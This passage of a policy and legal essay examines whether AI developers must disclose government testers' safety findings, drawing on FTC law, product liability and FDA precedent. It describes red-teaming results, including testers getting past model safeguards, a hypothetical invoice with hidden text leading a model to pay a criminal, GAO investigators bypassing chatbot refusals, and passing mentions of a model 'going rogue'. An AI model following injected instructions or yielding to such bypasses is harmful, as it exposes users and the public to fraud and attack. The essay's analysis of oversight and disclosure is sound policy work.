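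The FTC also warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. That warning is relevant to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reported AISI's finding of out-of-bounds attacks in the body but not in the overview. OpenAI could answer that the overview accurately reflected its own tests and that people who open a long technical document tend to read past the overview, but that answer would be much weaker for an advertisement.

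A company that makes no claims about its product faces less legal risk, but still some. International Harvester, a tractor maker, knew for years that hot fuel could spray from some of its tractors and burn the driver. In 1984 the FTC decided that the company's failure to warn farmers properly was unfair, though not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A developer that hid a serious danger from its users could break Section 5 in the same way, even if it never advertised its model as safe.

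The FTC's rules on deceptive advertising apply only to commercial speech. The FTC (2016) identifies commercial speech using factors from a 1988 decision about R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that had published an advertisement resembling an opinion article about a heart disease study. The FTC held that such an advertisement could still be commercial speech. A system card is harder to classify, because much of it is scientific and the law may require parts of it. But it describes a product the developer sells, and if the developer's sales staff sent the card to customers, the developer would struggle to deny that it was marketing.

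### When a tester's finding undermines a safety claim

A company needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) reasoned that consumers take such a claim to mean the company has a "reasonable basis" for it. A company without that basis therefore breaks the law even if its claim turns out to be true. For claims about health and safety, the FTC has defined a reasonable basis as "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011).

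How much evidence a company needs to support a claim depends partly on the harm the claim would do if false, the cost of testing it and what experts consider enough. In the earlier invented example, a tester got past a model's safeguards in 24 of 200 runs, and the developer fixed the fault but skipped the retest. Suppose the developer then advertises that its safeguards "reliably block dangerous requests". That claim could do great harm if false, and another 200 runs would probably cost little because the tester had already designed the test. The experts who found the fault also thought a retest was necessary. If the developer had done little testing of its own on the fix, it had no reasonable basis for the claim.

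A developer may still have that basis after adverse feedback, for example if it has since repaired the model and tested it thoroughly. But it has to weigh the bad result along with the good ones. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court largely upheld the FTC's case against a juice company that had advertised small studies suggesting heart benefits, although larger studies had found none.

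The FTC has already cited a government tester's results in a case about AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, of claiming "zero gender or racial bias" without adequate evidence. It cited tests by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled. NIST had published those results. CAISI's feedback is private, but the FTC could ask CAISI for it, and in 1984 the FTC wrote that it intended to rely on other agencies' findings "to the greatest extent possible".

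If a retest a month after launch finds no failures, the FTC may decide not to bring a case, but the developer still lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim.

### "Tested by the government" as an endorsement

Most consumers haven't heard of CAISI and don't know that it can't block a release, so they could reasonably take "tested by the US government" in an advertisement to mean that the model passed. If CAISI had advised against the release, the developer would be liable for implying that the model passed. Even after a good result, the phrase could mislead people into thinking that CAISI approves models.

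The FTC's endorsement guides require an organization's endorsement to reflect its collective judgment, so a developer couldn't claim that "CAISI found our model safe" based on one CAISI engineer's praise on a call.

NIST has faced the same problem with the laboratory instruments it calibrates and tests. Its regulations forbid using the results to imply that NIST approves a product, or that the results apply to similar items NIST hasn't tested. NIST wrote these rules for physical devices, and they may not cover CAISI's work, but they would suit AI models well because developers often change a model after the test.

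A false claim of government endorsement might also break the FTC's Impersonation Rule, which covers misrepresenting a government body's endorsement as well as posing as an official. Penalties may reach $53,088 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The FTC presents the rule mainly as a way to fight scams, so applying it to an AI developer's true but misleading statement would be ambitious. The rule defines government as federal, state, local and tribal bodies, so it probably doesn't cover claims about the UK's AISI.

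### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and METR, an independent group that tests AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation began before one of OpenAI's unreleased models went rogue, but Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) traces it to incidents that companies had reported since July. The FTC may have started with broader concerns and added the incidents later.

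Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each demand, which runs to more than 50 pages, the FTC asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

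The FTC asked for both marketing materials and safety documents, which suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Outsiders can't tell whether the demands mention CAISI or AISI by name, but a request for documents about safeguards could easily cover a tester's letter.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The S-1 also warned that Anthropic would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the administration's focus on the company during the inquiry appeared to confirm this. But the demand for testimony is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because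 the FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no dates for the testimony. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. He also said logs of the incidents showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If the FTC takes that view in a case, a developer will find it harder to blame its model.

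### State lawsuits and competitors

States have their own consumer protection laws, many of them similar to Section 5. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under these laws. They accused it of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also alleged that it failed to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for children, such as parental controls.

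Most of the reported allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable adults. To prove that OpenAI hid "known risks", the states must show what it knew, and a government tester's warning about the same risk would be strong evidence. The states want penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing and self-improving models, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. California's attorney general, who can also enforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements, told TheWrap that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic.

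In many states, including California, customers who have lost money can sue as well. If they complain about a defect the seller never mentioned, they generally have to show that the seller knew about it at the time of sale. The owners of some Hewlett-Packard laptops lost *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012) because they hadn't plausibly alleged that the company knew. A dated letter from a tester could be evidence that an AI developer knew about a defect before the sale.

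Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. If an advertisement is true but misleading, a competitor usually needs evidence, often from a survey, that the advertisement misled buyers. For example, it could show 500 likely customers the phrase "tested by the government" and ask whether they think the model passed. But a competitor is unlikely to know about a private letter before it sues. The competitor may also have received similar letters, which the other side could demand in return.

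The table compares these laws with the main rule for investors.

| | FTC Act, Section 5 | State consumer law | Lanham Act | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counts | Reasonable consumers, or the group the seller targeted | Usually reasonable consumers | The advertisement's audience | Reasonable investors |
| Proof of intent | Not needed | Usually not needed | Not needed | Needed |
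| Who can sue | The FTC | State attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Businesses whose sales or reputation suffered | The SEC and people who bought or sold the securities |
| Usual remedies | An order to stop, with refunds or penalties in some cases | Orders, penalties, refunds and sometimes damages | An order to stop, damages and sometimes the seller's profits | Damages for investors, and orders and penalties for the SEC |

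The FTC has the easiest case to prove but can't always get money for customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to win refunds in court allows only orders to stop the illegal conduct. The FTC now has to rely on slower or narrower powers to get refunds.

### The duty to warn

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for certain injuries their products cause. A product that works as designed can still be defective if its maker failed to warn users about a danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), an asbestos case, California's highest court limited the duty to warn to dangers that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time.

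Many states also recognize a duty to warn after the sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, it applies if:

- the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often meet these conditions more easily than a carmaker, because it can email its customers or put a notice on their screens. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it.

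A tester's written warning can prove that the developer knew about a danger and when it found out. Courts can usually admit the warning for that purpose without deciding whether the tester was right. The developer could still argue that the warning concerned another version of the model or a test with safeguards turned off, and so didn't reveal a danger in the product it sold.

This might tempt a developer to avoid government testing so that it never receives such a letter. The duty covers knowable dangers partly to prevent this. If ordinary testing would have revealed a weakness, not having tested doesn't excuse the developer's failure to disclose it.

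### Whether AI software is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished the contents from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

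An AI model resembles the book when it gives bad advice about mushrooms, but it is more like a faulty tool when it follows an attacker's instructions and deletes a company's files.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and let most of the case continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

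A later ruling was less favourable to claimants. In *Patterson v. Meta* (July 2025), a divided New York appeals court dismissed claims that defectively designed social media platforms had helped to radicalize a mass shooter. The majority relied largely on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. This defence would be weaker for an AI developer, because its own model writes the answers.

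Claimants can also sue for ordinary negligence, which doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly count software as a product. They also let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a tester's letter.

### Warning users without publishing the report

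A warning has to tell people at risk what could happen and how to avoid it. For example, a developer could write, "This model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents. Don't let it make payments without human approval." Users don't need to know that AISI found the weakness, how many attempts it made or what it thought about the release date. The developer can leave out the attack method, and may be able to give a useful warning even when the test is classified.

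Publishing the tester's report might not be an adequate warning. A small business may never open a long technical document, or may not realize that one line in a table applies to its accounting software.

Warning users does little to protect people from some of the worst dangers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people at risk have never used the model and could do nothing with the information. A duty to warn users would therefore make developers disclose little about the biological and cyber tests that matter most to government testers.

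### A business buyer with an undisclosed weakness

Suppose AISI tests a model with all its safeguards on and finds that text hidden in a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. AISI advises the developer to fix this before letting the model make payments. The developer releases the model without a fix. Its system card says that the model resisted 99% of hidden instructions in the developer's own tests and that "AISI also assessed this risk". A small trucking company reads the card, buys a $60,000 annual subscription and lets the model pay its invoices. A criminal sends an invoice containing hidden text, and the model pays him $400,000.

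The card is probably deceptive, because a reasonable buyer would think AISI's result was similar to the developer's. The FTC can protect organizations as well as households. In 2024 it settled a case against Evolv, which had exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A similar order could free the trucking company from its subscription, but the company can't itself sue under Section 5. A refund under California's unfair competition law would cover at most the subscription, because the $400,000 went to the criminal, not the developer.

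The company could recover much more by suing for fraud, but it would have to prove that the developer knew the card was misleading, or was reckless about it, and that the company relied on the card. AISI's letter would help prove knowledge or recklessness, and the company's internal emails discussing the card before the purchase would help prove reliance.

A claim under the contract is less promising. Software companies often limit their liability to a year's fees, in this case $60,000, which is 15% of the loss. Their terms may also exclude promises made outside the contract, such as those in a system card. California doesn't let a company use such limits to escape liability for its own fraud, but it usually enforces them for an ordinary breach of contract. A larger customer might have negotiated a clause requiring the developer to disclose every unfixed weakness that a tester had reported.

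The facts also support a claim for failure to warn. The developer knew about the danger, and advising its customer to require human approval for payments would probably have prevented the loss. The developer could answer that businesses already know hidden instructions are a risk, but its customer didn't know that 30% of AISI's attempts against this model had succeeded. The bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars product liability claims when the buyer has lost only money. If the hidden text had instead made the model switch off a warehouse's fire alarm, and a fire had injured a worker, the worker could sue over the missing warning. The liability cap in his employer's contract normally wouldn't bind him.

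## Should developers have to publish testers' findings?

A developer that wants to keep a tester's objection private can usually do so lawfully, as long as it makes no claim that the objection would contradict. The argument for making developers publish what government testers find has four premises:

1. The public and investors bear much of the risk when a developer releases a model.
2. They have no other reliable source on what the testers found.
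3. Developers gain by summarizing the findings favourably.
4. Publication would correct this at an acceptable cost.

Together, these premises support publishing the findings, but not necessarily requiring the developer to do it. The public would be served at least as well if testers published their own findings, so the case for requiring developers to publish depends partly on how reliably testers do.

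### The public's risk and the investors' risk

If someone uses a model to attack the electricity grid, most of the people who lose power will never have been the developer's customers or had a chance to refuse the risk.

Most people could not act on a test report themselves, but others could act on it for them, including legislators, insurers and the companies that run the power grid. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, even though few people living nearby have the training to interpret the data.

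Investors have a weaker claim. They choose the risk and expect to profit from it, although small shareholders can't demand the testers' letters as large funds can. And a duty based on investors' interests would cover only material findings.

### Whether the public has another source

The public can currently learn the results of CAISI's tests of American models only from the developers. It often has another source for the results of AISI's tests, though sometimes only after the model's release, as with the comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

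AISI's publications give the public and lawmakers some insight into what the most advanced models can do, so twenty organizations went too far when they wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that neither group has "any meaningful insight", in a letter published by ARI (2026). But AISI isn't a reliable source, because others can stop its testing at any time. It needs the developers' consent to test their models, and for some weeks that autumn it apparently needed the White House's as well.

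### What drug companies left out of their announcements

Outsiders can't measure how favourably AI developers summarize private feedback, because they can't read the feedback. For drugs, the FDA could compare companies' summaries with the feedback it had sent them. When it can't approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. For decades it kept these letters confidential, while the European Medicines Agency had to publish its reasons for rejecting drugs, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) pointed out.

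In 2015 Peter Lurie, an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues compared the letters with the companies' announcements in a study for the BMJ, a medical journal. They used 61 letters that the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013. Of these, 48 concerned conventional drugs and 13 biological products, according to Karst and Torrente's *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015). Lurie's team split each letter into statements and looked for matches in the company's press release.

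| What the FDA's letters contained | How much of it the press releases disclosed |
|---|---|
| 687 reasons for not approving a drug | 93 (14%) |
| 191 of those reasons, about whether the drug worked | 30 (16%) |
| 150 of those reasons, about safety | 22 (15%) |
| 32 letters calling for a new clinical trial | 19 (59%) |
| 7 letters reporting more deaths among patients who took the drug | 1 (14%) |

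Companies issued no press release after 11 of the letters, and after another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The other 37 companies disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons. Data in Pink Sheet (2015) show that companies whose drugs the FDA later approved disclosed a reason more often (68%) than the rest (56%), but with so few letters the difference could easily be due to chance.

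The 14% figure for all reasons, which people usually quote, is a poor measure of concealment because it counts a small point about manufacturing the same as a warning about deaths. The researchers also didn't expect a short press release to cover everything. The figure for new trials is more damaging. Of the 32 companies that the FDA told to run a new trial, 13 (41%) didn't mention it, so AVEO's omission was fairly common.

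What the companies did announce was typically accurate, Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). The problem was what they left out.

FDA researchers later found even less disclosure of "refuse-to-file" letters, which the agency sends when an application is too deficient to review. Companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them (5%), according to Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. If the 16 disclosed letters contained the average of about six reasons each, companies revealed roughly a third of the reasons in those letters. Most of the undisclosed reasons were in letters that companies didn't disclose at all, which a duty to publish would have covered but a rule against half-truths would not.

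Lurie and his colleagues worked for an agency that had been considering publishing the letters since 2010, and outsiders couldn't check their counts at the time. Karst and Torrente, lawyers who wrote on an FDA law blog, saw the study as part of a campaign to release the letters. These are reasons to want an independent check, but Lurie's team would have had trouble inventing the missing trials, since each company knew what its own letter said.

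It's unclear how well the study's findings apply to AI developers. A drug company has to explain why it can't sell its drug, but an AI developer can release a model over a tester's objection and has nothing to explain, so it may disclose less. But a system card has far more room than a press release, and OpenAI used some of that room to report AISI's unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that companies summarize in their own favour, but it doesn't show how often AI developers do so.

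### What happened when the FDA published the letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. These letters concerned drugs that the agency had since approved, and they didn't reveal much, according to Skadden's *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* (2025). In September the FDA released 89 more, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly. It would remove trade secrets but keep the companies' names. One of its stated aims was to make companies give investors complete information.

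Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, called investors' reaction to the policy "unanimously positive" and said publication gave smaller companies with inexperienced managers some guardrails, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The best evidence that publication added something came from an unnamed drug company that petitioned the FDA in April 2026 to stop publishing the letters. It complained that companies had never disclosed many of them and, in some cases, hadn't even announced that they had applied for approval. The petitioner meant this as proof of harm, but it also confirms that voluntary disclosure had left large gaps.

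Nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's comparison since the FDA began publishing, so it isn't known whether press releases have become more complete.

The policy also had drawbacks. The petitioner claimed that one letter, to Immedica Pharma, gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval. Many other letters were so heavily redacted that readers learned little from them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) objected that the FDA had broken with its long practice of keeping unapproved applications confidential. Companies that applied under the old practice have a fair complaint. A rule for AI could avoid this problem by covering only future tests, so that developers would know the terms before they handed over a model.

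The FDA's legal authority to publish some of the rejection letters was also in doubt. Its regulations treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that press releases with a "not-exact relationship" to the letters drove the agency's staff "crazy". But she said that publishing certain letters was "just not legal".

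The FDA stopped releasing letters in April 2026 after the petition, and a government spokesperson confirmed this to Fierce Biotech in July. Days later the agency published 14 more and said the pause was over, and it also proposed a rule that would explicitly allow its commissioner to release them, Fierce Biotech reported. By 12 November, the FDA appeared to have paused the releases again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

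The FDA began publishing its letters before it had settled who would redact them, how much notice companies would get and whether the law allowed publication. Redaction alone had stopped an earlier commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, from publishing them. He later wrote that the obstacle was always the staff time it would take, not industry's objections. Josh Morrison, an advocate of publication, quotes him in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. CAISI is much smaller than the FDA, but it also has much less to redact, with about 40 evaluations by May 2026 compared with more than 300 published FDA letters.

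### Would developers stop cooperating?

The most serious objection to a duty to publish is that developers could avoid it by refusing to be tested, which drug companies can't do because they need the FDA's approval. AI developers also have a lot to withhold. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. If developers had to publish the findings, they might send testers only the finished product, or nothing.

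Fixing a weakness in private protects more people than never finding it. Suppose developers now fix 60% of the weaknesses that testers report to them. If a duty to publish shamed them into fixing every one, but also led them to submit 40% fewer models for testing, the number of fixes would stay the same. If submissions fell further, fewer weaknesses would be fixed than under secrecy.

These numbers are invented, and the little real evidence there is suggests a smaller effect. AISI published its unfavourable comparison of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in November OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra still included a section on AISI's findings. But AISI can consider the risk of losing access when it decides what to publish, and a legal duty would remove that discretion.

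Congress could stop developers from opting out by making tests compulsory, as the twenty organizations asked. A smaller first step would be to make every large developer state, for each release, which government testers had access and for how long, or that none did. Refusals would then be public too. A developer might still rather report that no government tester had access than publish bad results, but customers and officials would ask why none had.

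### Frankness, attackers and frightening headlines

Like bank examiners, testers might also write less bluntly if the public could read their full reports. An engineer who now writes that a filter is useless might instead write that it has "room for improvement", or make the criticism only by phone. The developer would get worse advice, and courts and auditors would lose the written record they need to judge the developer's account.

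This is a good reason to keep drafts, emails and early concerns private, but not to withhold the final conclusion. A short statement of what the tester found and advised, written for publication, can be released without revealing the rest of the conversation. AISI already writes frankly in public, including about its own mistakes in the July 2026 tests.

Publishing findings could also help attackers, because even a general description that omits the exact method can narrow their search. If a tester reports that hidden text in invoices defeats a model, criminals know where to start. Delaying publication until a set deadline, as is usual for software flaws, would help.

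Readers may also misunderstand raw results, especially from small tests or tests with safeguards off. Drug companies have made similar complaints. According to Fierce Biotech, the biotech company Capricor objected to getting no notice before the FDA published its letter, and to a misreading of Capricor's data. A developer should be able to reply in the same document but not to veto the result, because a misleading summary from the developer also misinforms readers, in a direction the developer chose.

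### Shorter system cards

More liability could lead developers to publish less. System cards contain much that no law requires, such as OpenAI's explanation that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If every sentence about a tester might lead to a lawsuit, cautious lawyers will cut such explanations and keep only what the law requires. Under *Macquarie*, saying nothing is already legally safer in many cases.

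A duty to publish a minimum would stop developers from publishing nothing, but the minimum could easily become all that anyone publishes. Lawmakers could reduce this risk with a safe harbour that protects developers from liability for accurately reproducing a tester's statement. Developers would remain liable for their own claims, so they might still cut their explanations. That seems acceptable if they publish the tester's conclusion instead, since readers need the finding more than the developer's commentary.

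### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts give the government more room to compel commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts apply more demanding tests to laws that go further, and few laws survive the most demanding one, strict scrutiny.

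*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most useful precedent for a developer that objects to a duty to publish findings. California required large social media companies to report to its attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories of content. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, because they would reveal a company's opinions on controversial questions, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. California later agreed not to enforce it. A few weeks before that ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content.

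A developer could argue that a duty to publish is worse than California's demand for X's own opinions, because it would make a company print, in its own document, a critic's opinion that it rejects. Whether a model is "too dangerous to release" is also intensely debated in politics.

The strength of the objection depends on what developers have to say. "The tester succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts" is a fact about a product. "AISI advised us on 3 May not to release this version" reports an opinion, but AISI did in fact give that advice, and the developer can add that it disagrees. A duty to write "our model is unsafe" would be much harder to defend. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of an SEC rule that made some companies describe their products as not found to be "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic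 Republic of the Congo. The judges thought this forced the companies to confess to moral responsibility for a war.

Later cases about AI haven't settled the question. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content, including AI-made parody videos, partly because the label it required could have filled the whole screen. But in March 2026, another federal judge in California refused xAI's request to suspend a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech. That ruling was preliminary and concerned a different kind of information, but the two cases suggest that a short factual form would have a better chance of surviving a challenge than a long or accusatory one.

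The problem mostly disappears if the tester publishes the findings, because the government is then speaking for itself. But the developer's trade secrets still need protection. Federal employees can commit a crime by releasing them without legal authority, so Congress would have to give CAISI clear authority to publish, which the FDA lacked.

### Six possible remedies

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Lurie suggested three ways to fix the gap he had found: companies could publish the letters or say more about them, or the FDA could publish the letters itself. For AI there are at least six options, which differ mainly in who writes the account, who checks it and what stays secret.

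| Remedy | Who writes | Who checks | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester publishes | The tester | The developer, for errors and trade secrets | Attack methods, unfixed details and classified results | Officials can tell the tester to stop. |
| The tester approves the developer's summary | The developer | The tester | Anything both agree to leave out | The tester may soften its demands to keep its access. |
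| A fixed summary form | The developer | An auditor or the tester, if the law requires it | Anything the form doesn't ask for | Without a check, the developer may fill it in misleadingly. |
| Confidential filing with a public notice | The tester writes the findings and the developer writes the notice | A regulator | The findings | The public learns very little. |
| SEC reporting | The developer | The SEC, and investors who sue | Anything immaterial to investors | It misses dangers that don't affect the business. |
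| Reporting to government, other developers and experts | The developer | The recipients | Everything, as far as the public is concerned | Customers and investors get nothing directly. |

If the tester has to approve the developer's summary before publication, it can catch half-truths. But a tester that depends on the developer's consent would find it hard to insist on corrections. Its approval would also make the summary look official, so a weak tester that approved a bad summary could do more harm than one that had no role.

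A fixed form would work better if it asked for the facts that developers tend to leave out:

- which version the tester examined, and whether its safeguards were on
- the number of attempts and successes
- the tester's main conclusion and any advice about release
- what the developer changed, and whether anyone outside the company tested the change
- what the developer has withheld, and who required it to.

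Developers would also need to update the form, since testers may report more findings after a release. A rule could give developers ten days to add any serious one.

Under a confidential filing system, the developer would send the tester's full letter to a regulator, such as New York's new AI office, and publish a notice like "AISI reported four weaknesses, one of which remains unfixed." A buyer who read the notice would know to ask questions but wouldn't know what the weakness was. The system would mainly help enforcement, because an attorney general could compare the letter with the system card. Requiring a developer to hand over someone else's letter also raises fewer First Amendment problems than requiring it to write a new opinion. This option suits classified or dangerous findings best, provided the regulator has the necessary clearances.

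Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose the SEC option in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They want the SEC to treat AI much as it treats cybersecurity. A listed company would report a material AI incident within four business days on a Form 8-K and describe its AI risks and governance every year. Almost all of the 7,856 AI-related items they examined in 8-K filings from 1,741 companies concerned commercial ventures such as partnerships and licences.

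Strauss and colleagues also want Congress to reverse parts of a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, that let large companies stay private. The law raised the threshold at which a company must start reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and excluded employees who received their shares as pay from the count. A fund that pools many investors' money counts as only one shareholder. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and outside the reporting rules. Anthropic has since gone public, so the 8-K proposal would now cover it without a change to the JOBS Act.

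But the proposal has a deliberate gap in how it covers government feedback. It would require companies to report consequences for their operations, customers or finances, not "abstract" capabilities. Its examples of incidents include major outages and errors that require widespread repairs for customers. A tester's warning about a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone might not count. The SEC could fill the gap by listing a government tester's unresolved objection as an event that a company has to assess for materiality, but even then the public would hear only about objections that threatened the business.

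Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, base their proposal on safety instead of investment. Developers would give the government, other developers and independent experts the results of their internal and external safety tests, along with reports of near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models. Under a "reciprocity" rule, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own.

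Reciprocity is a clever answer to the fear that developers will withdraw, because a company that leaves loses something useful. The proposal would also tell other developers about weaknesses their own models may share, which a cautious public summary might not. But it doesn't deal with misleading summaries. An independent expert might notice that a system card contradicts a report she has read in confidence, but be unable to say so publicly. The scheme should therefore supplement public disclosure.

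### The Government Accountability Office's report

A recent report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, is an example of the government publishing test findings itself. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb and two to one involving an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these protections and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026).

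The GAO published its conclusion but withheld the prompts and methods. It also left the platforms' names out of the detailed findings, so readers know that all four failed but not how each one did. The 61-page report includes the companies' replies, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it. Anthropic also argued that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the platforms, and the GAO agreed.

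OpenAI reasonably asked where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had assembled the plans themselves from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, although CBS's headline implied that the platforms had done the planning. The GAO also noted that the details weren't new and that many were available online, though AI had cut work that might have taken weeks or months to hours. Readers can find the qualifications and both sides of the argument in the report, but not in the headline.

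The report answers several objections. The GAO could warn the public without showing attackers what to do. The companies could correct or dispute the findings but not control them. The First Amendment didn't prevent publication, because the companies replied voluntarily and the government wrote the rest. And because the GAO works for Congress, the White House can't order it to stop publishing the way it ordered CAISI to stop.

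But the GAO didn't need the developers' permission, because it tested products that anyone could use. It can't test an unreleased model without that permission. The report is also much less useful to a hospital or a power company choosing between the platforms, because its detailed findings don't name them. And the GAO was slow to publish. It tested in the spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, by which time the developers had newer models on sale.

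The delay could have mattered to investors too. Anthropic had replied to the GAO before publishing its S-1 on 26 October, but investors couldn't read the report until the day the company set its share price. The findings may well have been immaterial, since they covered all four companies and Anthropic had already warned about misuse. A tester's objection to one company's next model would more likely be material.

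For unreleased models, a tester could keep the GAO's format but name the model and version, give the number of attempts, and publish on the day of release. It would send the developer a draft ten days earlier, as the drug company's petition suggested for the FDA, so that the developer could ask for redactions and write its reply. Congress would have to put this in a statute, because officials can quickly suspend a publishing policy, as they did at both the FDA and CAISI. If the tester published nothing by the release date, the developer would have to publish the fixed form itself, or a notice that the findings are classified.
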